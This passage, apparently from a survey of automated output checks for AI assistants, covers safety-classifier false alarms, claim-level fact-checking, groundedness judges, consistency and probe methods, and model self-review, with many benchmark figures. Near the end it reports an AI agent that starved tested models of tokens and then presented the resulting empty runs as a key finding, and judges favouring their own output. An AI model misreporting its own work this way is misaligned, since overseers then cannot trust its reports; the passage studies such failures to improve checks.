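| OutGuard, with LLaVA | Li and Zhan, its developers | 95 | 75,000 | 0.13% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Lenin and colleagues, its developers | 81 | 143,000 | 0.06% |
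| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Wu and colleagues, outsiders | 89 | 148,000 | 0.06% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Hu, an outsider | 66 | 48,000 | 0.14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Hu, an outsider | 50 | 38,000 | 0.13% |

The rows come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the classifiers. They probably all understate how well the classifiers work in actual use, because test sets deliberately include many borderline cases and contain hardly any everyday messages. For this reason, Ovalle and colleagues advise companies to set the threshold on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

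For half of its flags to be right, a check that catches 93 of the 100 unsafe responses could wrongly flag only about 93 of the 999,900 safe ones, or one in 10,700. The Iris test contains 3,298 safe responses. A classifier with the required false alarm rate would most likely raise no false alarms on them, and so would one with a rate several times higher. A test set this small can't distinguish between the two, so a company has to run the check on real traffic to find out whether the rate is low enough.

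Anthropic did that, and a flag rate of 0.05% comes to about 500 flags in a million. Even if all 100 harmful responses were among them, 400 flags would be wrong, far fewer than 50,000. The two numbers don't show which system is better, because the systems cover different harms. Anthropic's covers only help with a few kinds of weapon, while the categories in Iris include fraud, harassment and self-harm, which are surely more common and harder to separate from ordinary conversation.

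The cascade also explains much of the difference. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 exchanges in a million, slightly more than Iris would flag. The second stage reduces that number to 500.

### Harm that the labels don't capture

All of these error rates depend on judgments about which responses are harmful, and people disagree about that. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard on their development data and the public sets. They attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some cases in both groups. Under their policy, for instance, a rude answer is safe if it gives no harmful help, but other policies forbid insults.

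For one of their comparisons, Ovalle and colleagues removed 16.2% of the responses in public test sets because two language models agreed that the labels conflicted with Reflection's policy. Almost nine in ten of the removed responses had the label "harmful". This filtering makes the comparison fairer to a classifier with a fixed policy, but it also removes the cases on which companies differ. People and models also disagree on some labels. The panel of models that labelled Iris's training data matched the majority of three human reviewers on 83% of responses.

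Other harms depend on facts outside the conversation. The classifiers that Wu and colleagues tested received the prompt and the response but no information about the user. The right verdict can depend on who is asking, as with the neighbour who asked about the kettle refund. An order's delivery address is useful to the account holder but dangerous if a violent former partner obtains it, so no single label on the reply can be right in both cases. Tool results might help distinguish the two by showing who had logged in, but the Iris test has no tool calls, and HaloGuard reads tool results only where they appear in the response.

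Some advice is harmful only to certain people. "You can take ibuprofen for the headache" is reasonable for most adults, and anyone labelling test data would mark it safe, but a user who takes a blood thinner could bleed internally after following it. If the user mentioned the blood thinner ten messages earlier, a classifier that reads the whole conversation has the information it needs, but it may not have a category for this kind of harm. Iris's 14 categories include self-harm and illegal activities, but not bad medical advice.

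## Tests of automated checks for factual accuracy

A safety classifier would pass the sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904", because a wrong date doesn't violate a safety policy. To find the error (she won it in 1903), a check needs evidence from outside the answer, or at least a sign that the model was unsure. Developers can look for such errors in five main ways: searching for evidence on each claim, comparing the answer with documents they already have, sampling several answers, reading the model's internal activations, or testing the answer against formal rules.

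### One claim at a time

Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and the assistant drafts this answer: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She discovered polonium with her husband, Pierre. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, and was the first person to win two." A claim-level check takes the draft through five steps:

1. A language model splits it into claims. There are five here: the birthplace, the discovery, the physics prize, the chemistry prize and the record.
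2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "Was the first person to win two" becomes "Marie Curie was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes".
3. The system looks for evidence on each claim, in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the web.
4. A judge model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. It should reject the 1904 date and accept the other four claims.
5. The system combines the verdicts, here into a score of 4/5, or 80%.

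The score comes from *FActScore* (2023), which made this way of checking popular. For an answer *y* with a list of claims *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, it is

*f*(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) Σ 1[*a* is supported by *C*],

where the sum runs over every claim *a* in the list, and the bracket counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's overall FActScore is the average of *f* over the questions that it answers.

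An average accuracy score is fine for comparing models, but a release check has to decide whether to show a single answer. If an answer makes five claims and only the date is wrong, it scores 80%, which is hard to use for that decision because the user would still see a wrong date.

SAFE, a method from 2024, searches the web instead of a fixed collection, which covers far more topics but takes many calls. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, count up to 13 for a single claim: two to make it self-contained and decide whether it is relevant, five to write search queries, five to run the searches and one to give a verdict.

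Splitting answers into separate claims caused few errors in one test. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people compared 410 extracted claims with the 15 answers they came from. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 needed more context to make sense. But adding context can also change a claim. *TriQua* (2026) found that VeriScore, another claim-level method, produced the most self-contained claims of the methods compared, but its claims followed less often from the original text.

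### Error rates and costs of claim checks

Zheng and colleagues tested several of these methods on 6,954 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. The last column gives each method's miss rate.

| Method | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 107 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50% |
| FActScore | 36 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, judging without search | 0 | 42% |
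| VeriFastScore | 16 | 36% |
| EAVer, Zheng and colleagues' own method | 3 | 36% |

EAVer needs so few searches because it groups claims about the same person or thing, searches only when it is unsure about a group, and reuses what it finds. For the Curie answer, one search might be enough to check all five claims.

Surprisingly, Claude Opus 4.8 did better without search than three of the methods that search, probably partly because Zheng and colleagues ran the older pipelines on GPT-4.1, a weaker model. Opus did much worse on a second set of claims, accepting 69% of the unsupported ones, compared with 42% for EAVer. A fact-checker's miss rate therefore depends heavily on whose claims it checks.

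A search can also return the wrong evidence for a claim that sounds familiar. Zheng and colleagues give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, so many pages mention both years, and a judge can easily confuse them. EAVer was right on 85% of the claims it had marked as high-confidence and 80% of the low-confidence ones, but only 67% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues attribute the result for low-confidence claims to the rare names or technical terms they often contain, which make searches precise.

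Giving the judge more evidence doesn't necessarily help either. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as a judge of whole sentences from 380 long answers. It missed 84% of the unsupported sentences when given ten search results per sentence and 89% when given twenty, apparently because the additional text was mostly noise. When the system picked out the unclear parts of a sentence and searched again for those, the miss rate fell to 48%, but the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 11%.

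With GPT-5.1, a newer model, the complete method made different mistakes. It missed only 20% of the unsupported sentences but flagged 33% of the supported ones. About a fifth of the sentences in the test were unsupported, so roughly 37% of the flagged sentences were unsupported. If the system withholds any answer with a flagged sentence, and false alarms are independent, an answer of five supported sentences has a 13% chance (0.67⁵) of reaching the user.

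Wang and colleagues also measured how much computation the checks used. The answers averaged 465 words, and for each one SAFE used 94 searches and 125 calls to a language model. The model generated about 23,000 tokens, more than thirty times the length of the answer. ElementCheck needed 21 searches and 26 calls. Even this is a lot to do while a user waits, so claim-level checks suit a long research report better than a chat message.

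### Comparing an answer with supplied documents

A groundedness check doesn't search for evidence because the developer supplies it. The services from AWS and Microsoft work this way, and so do the judge models in FACTS Grounding, a test that Google DeepMind and other parts of Google run. Each judge reads a document, a user's request and a long response, and rejects the response if it contains even one claim that needs support from the document but lacks it.

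Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their percentages work out to the following counts:

| Judge model | Ungrounded responses passed, of 68 | Grounded responses flagged, of 252 | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, revised instructions | 22 | 69 | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, original instructions | 49 | 18 | 79.1% |
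| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised instructions | 35 | 42 | 75.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original instructions | 58 | 3 | 80.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was right most often, although it passed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. A check that passed everything would have been right 78.8% of the time, more often than GPT-5 with the revised instructions. Cheng and colleagues sensibly ignored overall accuracy and chose GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the revised instructions, because they did best when both kinds of error counted equally. Slightly rewording the judge's instructions cut GPT-5's miss rate from 72% to 32% but raised its false alarm rate from 7% to 27%.

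A developer who buys or builds a groundedness check should therefore expect to retest it whenever the instructions change. The judges here are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A groundedness check at least costs little, since it can be a single call to a model.

### The FACTS scores

FACTS tests the models that write answers, and its scores give some idea of how many errors a check has to deal with. There are four tests:

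| Test | Task | Best score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Write a long response using only a supplied document | 74.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Parametric | Answer a factual question from memory | 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Search | Answer a harder question using web search | 83.8% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | 46.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 68.8%. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the model's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the search test and 35% lower on the memory test. But it scored lower than the older model on Grounding, 69.0% against 74.2%. A model can evidently become more accurate about the world while keeping less strictly to the document it is given, so a company whose assistant answers from the company's documents shouldn't rely on the average.

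According to a newsletter by Doroshenko, the leading scores by March 2026 were 76.2% on Grounding, from GPT-5.2, and 78.9% on Parametric and 85.6% on Search, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, a later model, was the least likely to hallucinate in the benchmarks it covers.

The judges' mistakes limit what a Grounding score can show. At the false alarm rates measured on the 320 responses, GPT-5 would pass 73% of the responses from a model that never strayed from the document, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass 83%. The model would score about 78%, barely more than GPT-5.2 did. Those rates may not hold for newer models' responses, but if they do, much of the gap between GPT-5.2's score and 100% comes from the judges' mistakes.

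Scores on the other tests probably understate how accurate models are in everyday use, because Cheng and colleagues chose difficult questions. The memory test, for example, includes only questions that five open models all got wrong. The memory test also shows why a developer should count wrong answers separately from abstentions. OpenAI's o3 answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5, 57.0% against 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so o3 answered about 41% of them incorrectly, compared with 31% for GPT-5.

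### A list of 20 documents out of 4,772

A groundedness check relies on complete evidence. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a search tool that returned incomplete evidence to the Pilsudski Institute's AI research assistant in New York. The assistant covers an archive of 17,807 historical documents, and the tool finds documents by date but returns at most 20. The archive held 4,772 matching documents for 1920, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)". The assistant could report 20 as the total, and a judge model that compared its answer with the tool result would find no discrepancy.

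The search itself had worked correctly. The fault was in the formatter, the piece of software that turns a tool's result into text for the model. Jeffries found four kinds of omission in this system:

- A search within a document reported that it had covered the full text, but it had read only the first million characters. One search term first appeared 72 characters later.
- Lists of results didn't mention that they were cut short.
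- An early version of one tool gave estimated page numbers as if they were exact.
- Documents and page scans had separate numbering systems, and the output didn't say which one a number belonged to.

To measure the effect, Jeffries wrote two versions of the same tool results, one with the omissions and one that stated the limits clearly. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then answered questions from them, in 1,200 runs altogether. The main results cover 960 of these:

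| Omission | Answers with an unsupported claim, original wording | Same, clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool searched | 100% | 8% |
| Whether the list was complete | 62% | 0% |
| Whether a value was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system applied | 100% | 94% |

Judge models made the same mistakes. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers about the first three kinds of omission and gave each to three judges. The judges accepted the answers all 90 times when they saw the original tool results, and rejected the same answers all 90 times when they saw the clear ones. The wording of the tool results therefore caused the difference in verdicts.

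The question the judges were asked also mattered. In a separate test, Jeffries used 46 false answers that the models had written themselves. Judges who saw only the tool result accepted 96% when asked whether it supported the answer, and 98% when asked whether the answer was correct. With the missing facts added, they still accepted 61% as supported, but none as correct. A check for support can apparently miss a contradiction in the evidence it is given, because some of that evidence does fit the answer.

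Clear wording hardly helped with the numbering systems, the case most directly relevant to citations. The real assistant had once cited a document number as a page scan number. All but two of the document numbers were also valid scan numbers, so the reference looked fine but led to an unrelated page. A check that only confirms that the link opens would have passed it. In the experiment, models kept making this mistake even when a label gave the type of number, and Jeffries concludes that the software should reject numbers of the wrong type.

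These percentages come from cases chosen to cause trouble, so they don't show how common such omissions are. The models also got only one tool result and one attempt, whereas a deployed agent could have searched again. The clear version contained some instructions as well as facts, such as a warning not to tell the user that a term is absent, so facts alone might have helped less. Still, the problem isn't confined to one archive. Jeffries gave coding agents a short prompt for finding such formatters, and the agents found one in each of two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes.

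### Agreement among several answers

SAFESHIELD's consistency check samples several answers, which requires no outside evidence. A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time because it generates its words partly at random.

Comparing the wording would be misleading, since "five working days" and "one working week" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy therefore groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

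*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

(A fuller version weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it.) Suppose the kettle shop's system samples ten answers about when a refund will arrive. Seven give five working days, two give ten, and one gives three. Then

*H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give ln 10, or about 2.30, and the developer has to choose a threshold somewhere in between. If all ten answers give five working days, the entropy is zero and the claim passes. It passes even if the shop's help page is out of date, because every sample repeats the same mistake.

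Zhou and colleagues tested SAFESHIELD's consistency check, which uses a related measure of agreement. They had a small model answer confusing questions and took 400 of the answers, of which 64 contained invented facts. With five samples per question, the measure had an AUC of 0.723, meaning that it rated a random faulty answer as more suspicious than a random correct one 72.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the same small model directly whether the answer was right gave an AUC of 0.607. A fact-checking prompt from NVIDIA's toolkit, used with the same model, reached only 0.651 even when it included the correct evidence. Agreement was the best signal tested, but its AUC is too low for a check that blocks answers by itself.

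The method may work better with stronger models. Kalai and colleagues tried a two-answer check on Gemini 3 Pro, and it stopped about two thirds of the wrong answers and one in seven of the right ones. The model repeated the remaining third of the wrong answers, and more samples would catch only some of those.

Each sample requires another generation. Long answers need more, because two biographies can agree on ten facts and differ on one, so the system has to ask a separate question about each claim. Checking the five Curie claims with ten samples each would take 50 short answers. The questions also have to be self-contained, because a model can't answer "Where was she born?" without knowing who "she" is.

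### Reading the model's activations

A probe can check a response without generating additional answers. It works like Anthropic's safety probe, except that a developer trains it on statements labelled true or false. Once trained, it adds almost no delay, but it needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have.

A model's activations may contain useful information even when its answer is wrong. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, report that leading models encode nearly all of the facts in their tests but have trouble recalling many of them. If a model encodes the right date, a probe might detect that a wrong one, such as "1904", doesn't fit. But Calderon and Yona studied recall, not error detection, so their result doesn't show how often a probe would miss errors. The probe would also need to be able to read the correct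 fact from the activations at the moment the model writes the wrong one.

A probe can't detect an error that the model has learned as a fact. If a model confirms both the old and the new version of an updated fact, as Davidson and colleagues' models did, a probe trained on it might well accept both too. The activations also can't show whether a refund went through if the tool result is wrong. If most of the true statements in the training set are well known, the probe may learn to recognise familiar statements instead of true ones. It would then accept a popular myth and flag an obscure truth. The developer can test for this with true and false statements on topics that weren't in the training set, including some common misconceptions.

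### Testing an answer against formal rules

Some answers depend on rules that a company has written itself. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, the part of AWS's product that tests responses against logical rules, are made for such cases. Suppose the kettle shop accepts any return within 30 days of delivery, and returns of faulty goods within a year. If *d* is the number of days since delivery, *F* means that the kettle is faulty and *R* means that the customer can return it, the rule is

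*R* ⇔ (*d* ≤ 30) or (*F* and *d* ≤ 365).

Suppose the assistant drafts, "Your kettle arrived 45 days ago, so you can't return it." A language model translates the draft into *d* = 45 and "not *R*", and a logic program compares these with the rule. The result depends on *F*, which the draft doesn't mention. The draft is right if the kettle works, but if the customer reported in their first message that it arrived broken, then *F* is true and the program can prove the draft wrong. The program can also identify the rule and the fact that the draft conflicts with, which gives the model a specific error to correct.

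The logic in the last step is exact, but the two translations before it can introduce errors. A language model may interpret "arrived broken" as damage in the post and set *F* to false, and the program will then prove the wrong conclusion without any sign of error. The shop's written rule may also be incomplete, as with the data top-ups in the telephone-company tests by Bhat and colleagues. A vendor's accuracy figure for a rule-based check is therefore informative only if it covers the translations as well as the logic.

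Rules of this kind suit questions that company policy settles, such as those about refunds, leave entitlements and loan conditions, but not questions about historical facts, such as the dates of Marie Curie's prizes.

### Errors outside the reach of these checks

Outdated documents are one gap, which the FACTS tests barely cover because they mostly avoid questions whose answers change. Cheng and colleagues kept a question in the search test only if three people agreed that its answer was unlikely to change within five years. Questions in the memory test must be about fixed facts or name a date. A model's score on these tests is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy on prices, opening hours or who runs a company.

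FActScore also doesn't penalize omissions. It measures the share of an answer's claims that are right, so an answer that said only "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would score 100%. *FactReasoner* (2025) adds a measure of recall, which requires choosing a number *K* of supported claims that a full answer should have. In its example, an answer has 14 claims, 6 of them supported, and *K* is 7. Precision is 6/14 (43%), recall is 6/7 (86%), and the combined F1 score is 57%. Adding recall rewards longer answers, but it doesn't show whether the six supported claims are the ones the user needed.

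FACTS Grounding uses a separate judgement to catch short, evasive answers. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell and the model replies only that the company faced challenges, the judges disqualify the reply even though the document supports it. For questions about images, people list the essential facts for each question in advance. A release check can't have such a list for a question that nobody has asked before.

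A claim can also be true but not apply to the user. Suppose somebody who lives in Canada asks whether they need a visa for a holiday, and the assistant answers that Canadian citizens can visit for 90 days without one. A search would confirm this, but the user may have a Brazilian passport. Catching the problem would require checking whether the answer assumes a citizenship the user never mentioned, which none of the five methods does.

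Errors can also come from how claims are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that merges facts about different people named Dick Hanley. Wikipedia supports every claim in it, so it gets a FActScore of 100%, but a reader would believe in a man who never existed. An answer can also draw a bad conclusion from two correct statements. The tests offer little evidence about this kind of error too, because the people who wrote the requests for FACTS Grounding were told to avoid any that needed logical or mathematical reasoning.

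Finally, FActScore is less suited to questions that have no settled answer. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), it assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that all claims are equally important. These assumptions are reasonable for a question about a scientist's birthplace, but less so for one about whether a country should build more nuclear power stations. An answer to the second question could cite ten accurate figures on costs and omit safety, and a check of each claim would still give it a perfect score.

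## Tests of models that review drafts for quality

An answer can pass a fact-check and still leave out something important, ignore half the question, or be much longer than the user wanted. Companies look for these quality problems using ordinary software, the model that wrote the draft, or another model.

### Checks that need no model

Ordinary software can check that a response has a valid format, isn't too long and has no empty required fields, and that its links open and its code runs. The kettle shop might require every refund message to give an amount and an arrival time in under 300 characters. "We refunded $40 to your card today. It should arrive within five working days" would pass. These checks take very little computing power and always give the same result on the same text. But a message can pass even if a link opens the wrong page or the arrival time is wrong.

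How much of a draft's quality rule-based checks can cover depends on how much of it someone has written down as rules. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that plan trips from a long list of requirements. A rule-based comparison of each plan with the request and the tool results found a conflict in 27 of 112 failed plans, or 24%. The official grader for the same test also uses only rules, but it detects every failure that the test counts, because the test's designers wrote the requirements in a form that software can check. A shop could write such requirements for refund messages, which are much alike, but not for a request that nobody foresaw.

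One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes a comparison with human experts in which AI lost mainly because it formatted results badly or didn't follow instructions exactly, rather than because it made factual errors. Software could catch some of these simple faults, such as a missing section or a file of the wrong type.

### Review by a model

A developer can use a model to review drafts. With a checklist, the model turns the user's request into separate requirements and compares the draft with each. With critique and rewrite, it comments freely on the draft and then writes a new one. This can fix faults that wouldn't be on a checklist, such as a cold tone, but the model may also change things that were fine.

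A separate judge model only gives a score or a verdict, and the system decides what to do with it. A judge can also choose among several drafts of the same reply, but choosing a draft doesn't fix it. For example, if every draft of a reply about a refund leaves out when the money will arrive, the chosen draft will too.

PIVOT uses a checklist. It adds four prompts to an agent's work. PLAN asks for a plan before the first tool call, INSPECT asks for a progress check after every three rounds of tool calls, and EVOLVE asks for a different approach when a call fails. VERIFY comes once, just before the final answer, and has four steps:

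1. Reread the question and list every requirement in it.
2. Mark each requirement as met or unmet.
3. Fix each unmet requirement if the information is there. Otherwise, note what is missing and give the best available answer.
4. Check that the answer has the format the user asked for.

The kettle customer asked for a refund and wanted to know when it would arrive. If the draft says only "We refunded $40 to your card today," it leaves out the arrival time. The model can add this if it has read the shop's help page, or say that it doesn't know. The prompt also tells the model not to discard its work. Zhang and colleagues report that without this instruction, agents sometimes throw away a good answer and start again.

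They tested the system by removing one stage at a time. The table gives scores out of 100 for the travel plans:

| Model | Plain agent | All four stages | Without VERIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 28.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.2 | 53.7 | 44.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.9 | 76.5 | 60.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.0 | 89.3 | 76.4 |

Removing VERIFY lowered scores by 13.3 points on average, more than removing any other stage, and left four of the five models performing worse than the plain agent. This drop probably overstates the value of a final checklist, because VERIFY in this version of PIVOT also identifies which requirements are still unmet, so removing it weakens the repairs too. Adding VERIFY alone to the plain agent would be a cleaner test.

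A check at the end plausibly helps because the plain agents did all their reasoning in their first turn and almost none when they wrote the final plan. In all 27 plans with a conflict, the agent had already found the right value but wrote a wrong one into the plan. A larger reasoning budget didn't consistently help, since the models used only about 230 of the 1,024 tokens they already had.

A final review may come too late for a repair. Zhang and colleagues took 20 failed plans and restarted the work from successive steps to find the last step from which a model could still succeed. In 18 of the 20, that step came before the final one. A reviewer might notice that a planned trip exceeds the budget, but the agent would have to redo some of its searches to fix it.

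Finding the faults was also much harder than repairing them. On a set of shopping tasks, an agent with Opus 4.6 succeeded 50.8% of the time without PIVOT and 55.8% with it when the model judged its own work. Success rose to 98.3% when the model received feedback from the test's grader on which requirements it had missed, but not on how to meet them. A live assistant has no such grader, but a company that can write its requirements as rules can get some of the same benefit.

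### Whether a second look helps

Early results on self-review were discouraging. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models asked to reconsider their reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve it and sometimes made it worse. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown prompted models correcting themselves from their own feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to it. Some reported successes had used the correct answers, which a live assistant doesn't have, to guide the revision.

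Models also treat their own text differently from outside text. *Cross-Context Review* cites a study in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. The paper therefore proposes reviewing a draft in a new session, where the model receives it as somebody else's work.

Newer results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that Self-Refine, a critique-and-rewrite method, raised average scores on six tests. The gains ranged from 1.1 points on common-sense questions to 22.1 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. But the starting score on GPQA was 18.6%, and guessing would give about 25% if the questions had their usual four options, so some of that gain may come from putting answers into a usable form.

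Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, who is not the Zhang of *PIVOT*, tested 29 open models on reading, arithmetic and questions about cause and effect. Self-review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. If *a* is the accuracy of the first drafts, *r* the share of wrong answers that review corrects and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

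Δ = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

On the reading test, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because 89.3% of its first answers were right, so it made 122 corrections but 159 new errors. With the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 80%, it would have gained 2.7 points. Review breaks even when the starting accuracy, *a*, equals *r*/(*r* + *h*), where *r* is the share of wrong answers corrected and *h* is the share of right answers spoiled. Here, that is about 87%. As first answers become more accurate, a reviewer therefore has to spoil a smaller share of the right ones to be useful.

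Reviewing can also raise a model's overall accuracy a lot while making many right answers wrong. On the arithmetic test, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Zhang tried five review prompts with 11 models on the reading test. All five lowered average accuracy, and those that pushed the model harder to change its answer did more harm.

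One remedy is to review only the answers that seem to need it. Zhang trained a small program to choose them using signals in the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading test, the program raised accuracy from 80.8% to 86.0%, while reviewing every answer lowered it to 72.3%. With another model, the program gained nothing, while reviewing every answer would have gained 27.6 points. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, so a company should probably test such a program on its own traffic against always reviewing and never reviewing.

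How much self-review helps depends heavily on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles in which the model must make a formula true. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Self-review removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%.

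On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Only 35% were right to begin with, so it lost more than a third of its correct answers. This fits the theory that checking helps most when it avoids a search for the answer. A reviewer can check a draft far more reliably against "under 300 characters" or "include both dates" than against "give sound advice".

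Developers can also train a model to check its own answers for consistency. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) built training examples in which a model answers a trivia question, answers a related question about the same fact, and then answers the first question again. If its two answers to the first question conflict, the example ends with an abstention. The training skips the wrong answers in these examples so that the model learns the routine without learning the false facts.

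On new trivia questions, the main version of this training cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7%, while its right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell by 4.7 points, but its right answers fell by 4.9. All the models were fairly small. Like other consistency checks, the routine misses errors that a model repeats.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

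Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong. If a reviewer's mistakes are independent of the writer's and it misses 20% of the wrong drafts, users receive a wrong response 2% of the time. If the reviewer tends to overlook the same errors as the writer and misses 60% of the wrong drafts, that rises to 6%.

A reviewer doesn't have to be very bad to miss 60% of the writer's errors. Suppose it shares half of those errors and always passes them, and misses 20% of the rest. Its miss rate is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. Adding a second reviewer of the same kind barely helps. If 10% of the writer's responses contain an error, one such reviewer would let through errors in 6% of all responses, and two would let through 5% + 5% × 0.2 × 0.2, or 5.2%. Two fully independent reviewers that each miss 20% of errors would let through 0.4%.

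Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

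Using a reviewer from a different company helps less than one might expect. On the first leaderboard, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. The regression by Kim and colleagues predicts that two models from different companies would agree about 74% of the time if each were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, but if the pattern has continued, today's strongest models may make especially similar mistakes.

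Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, counting an answer as correct if the judge had chosen the same one. The judges gave weaker models too much credit because they shared some of their errors, and in some cases gave even more to models from their own company. They gave stronger models too little credit, because this kind of judge marks a right answer as wrong whenever it got the question wrong itself. If a company saves money by having a small model review a large one, the small model may therefore flag many good answers.

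Panels of judges are a common remedy for bias, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that several smaller judges from different vendors can reduce it. A panel can average out the quirks of single judges, but *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that averaging does not remove the biases they share. In its data, judges' ratings of how wordy a response was had a correlation of 0.87 with the response's length, so they added little to a word count. The correlation for human raters was 0.44, presumably because people considered whether the words were needed.

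### Preference for the model's own work

A judge may also favour text because the same model wrote it. *UDA* (2025) had several models compare answers to one set of questions. Some rated their own answers far higher than the other judges did, and some rated them lower. The differences ranged from −38% to +90%. A developer therefore can't assume that a particular judge has this bias, or apply the same correction to every judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like them.

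A model may prefer its own wrong answer because the question is hard, not because it favors its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more often a judge prefers its own poor answers than equally poor answers from a similar model. If a judge picks its own bad answers 60% of the time and the other model's equally bad ones 55% of the time, the self-preference is 5 percentage points.

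Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks that its own staff do. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models preferred their own output to better human work.

That last finding could reflect self-preference or a failure to recognise good research. A judge from another model family might help with self-preference, but it won't help if models in general can't recognise good research.

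The earlier round of this study, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), gives examples of what self-review has to catch. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that counted empty results would have flagged the problem, though someone would still have had to work out the cause. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered graphic, a fault that no simple rule covers.

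The best models in that round met 65% of the items on Epoch's grading checklists, but a human's work with the same faults would have been rejected or sent back. Epoch now automates part of its basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

### Good answers made worse, slower or vaguer

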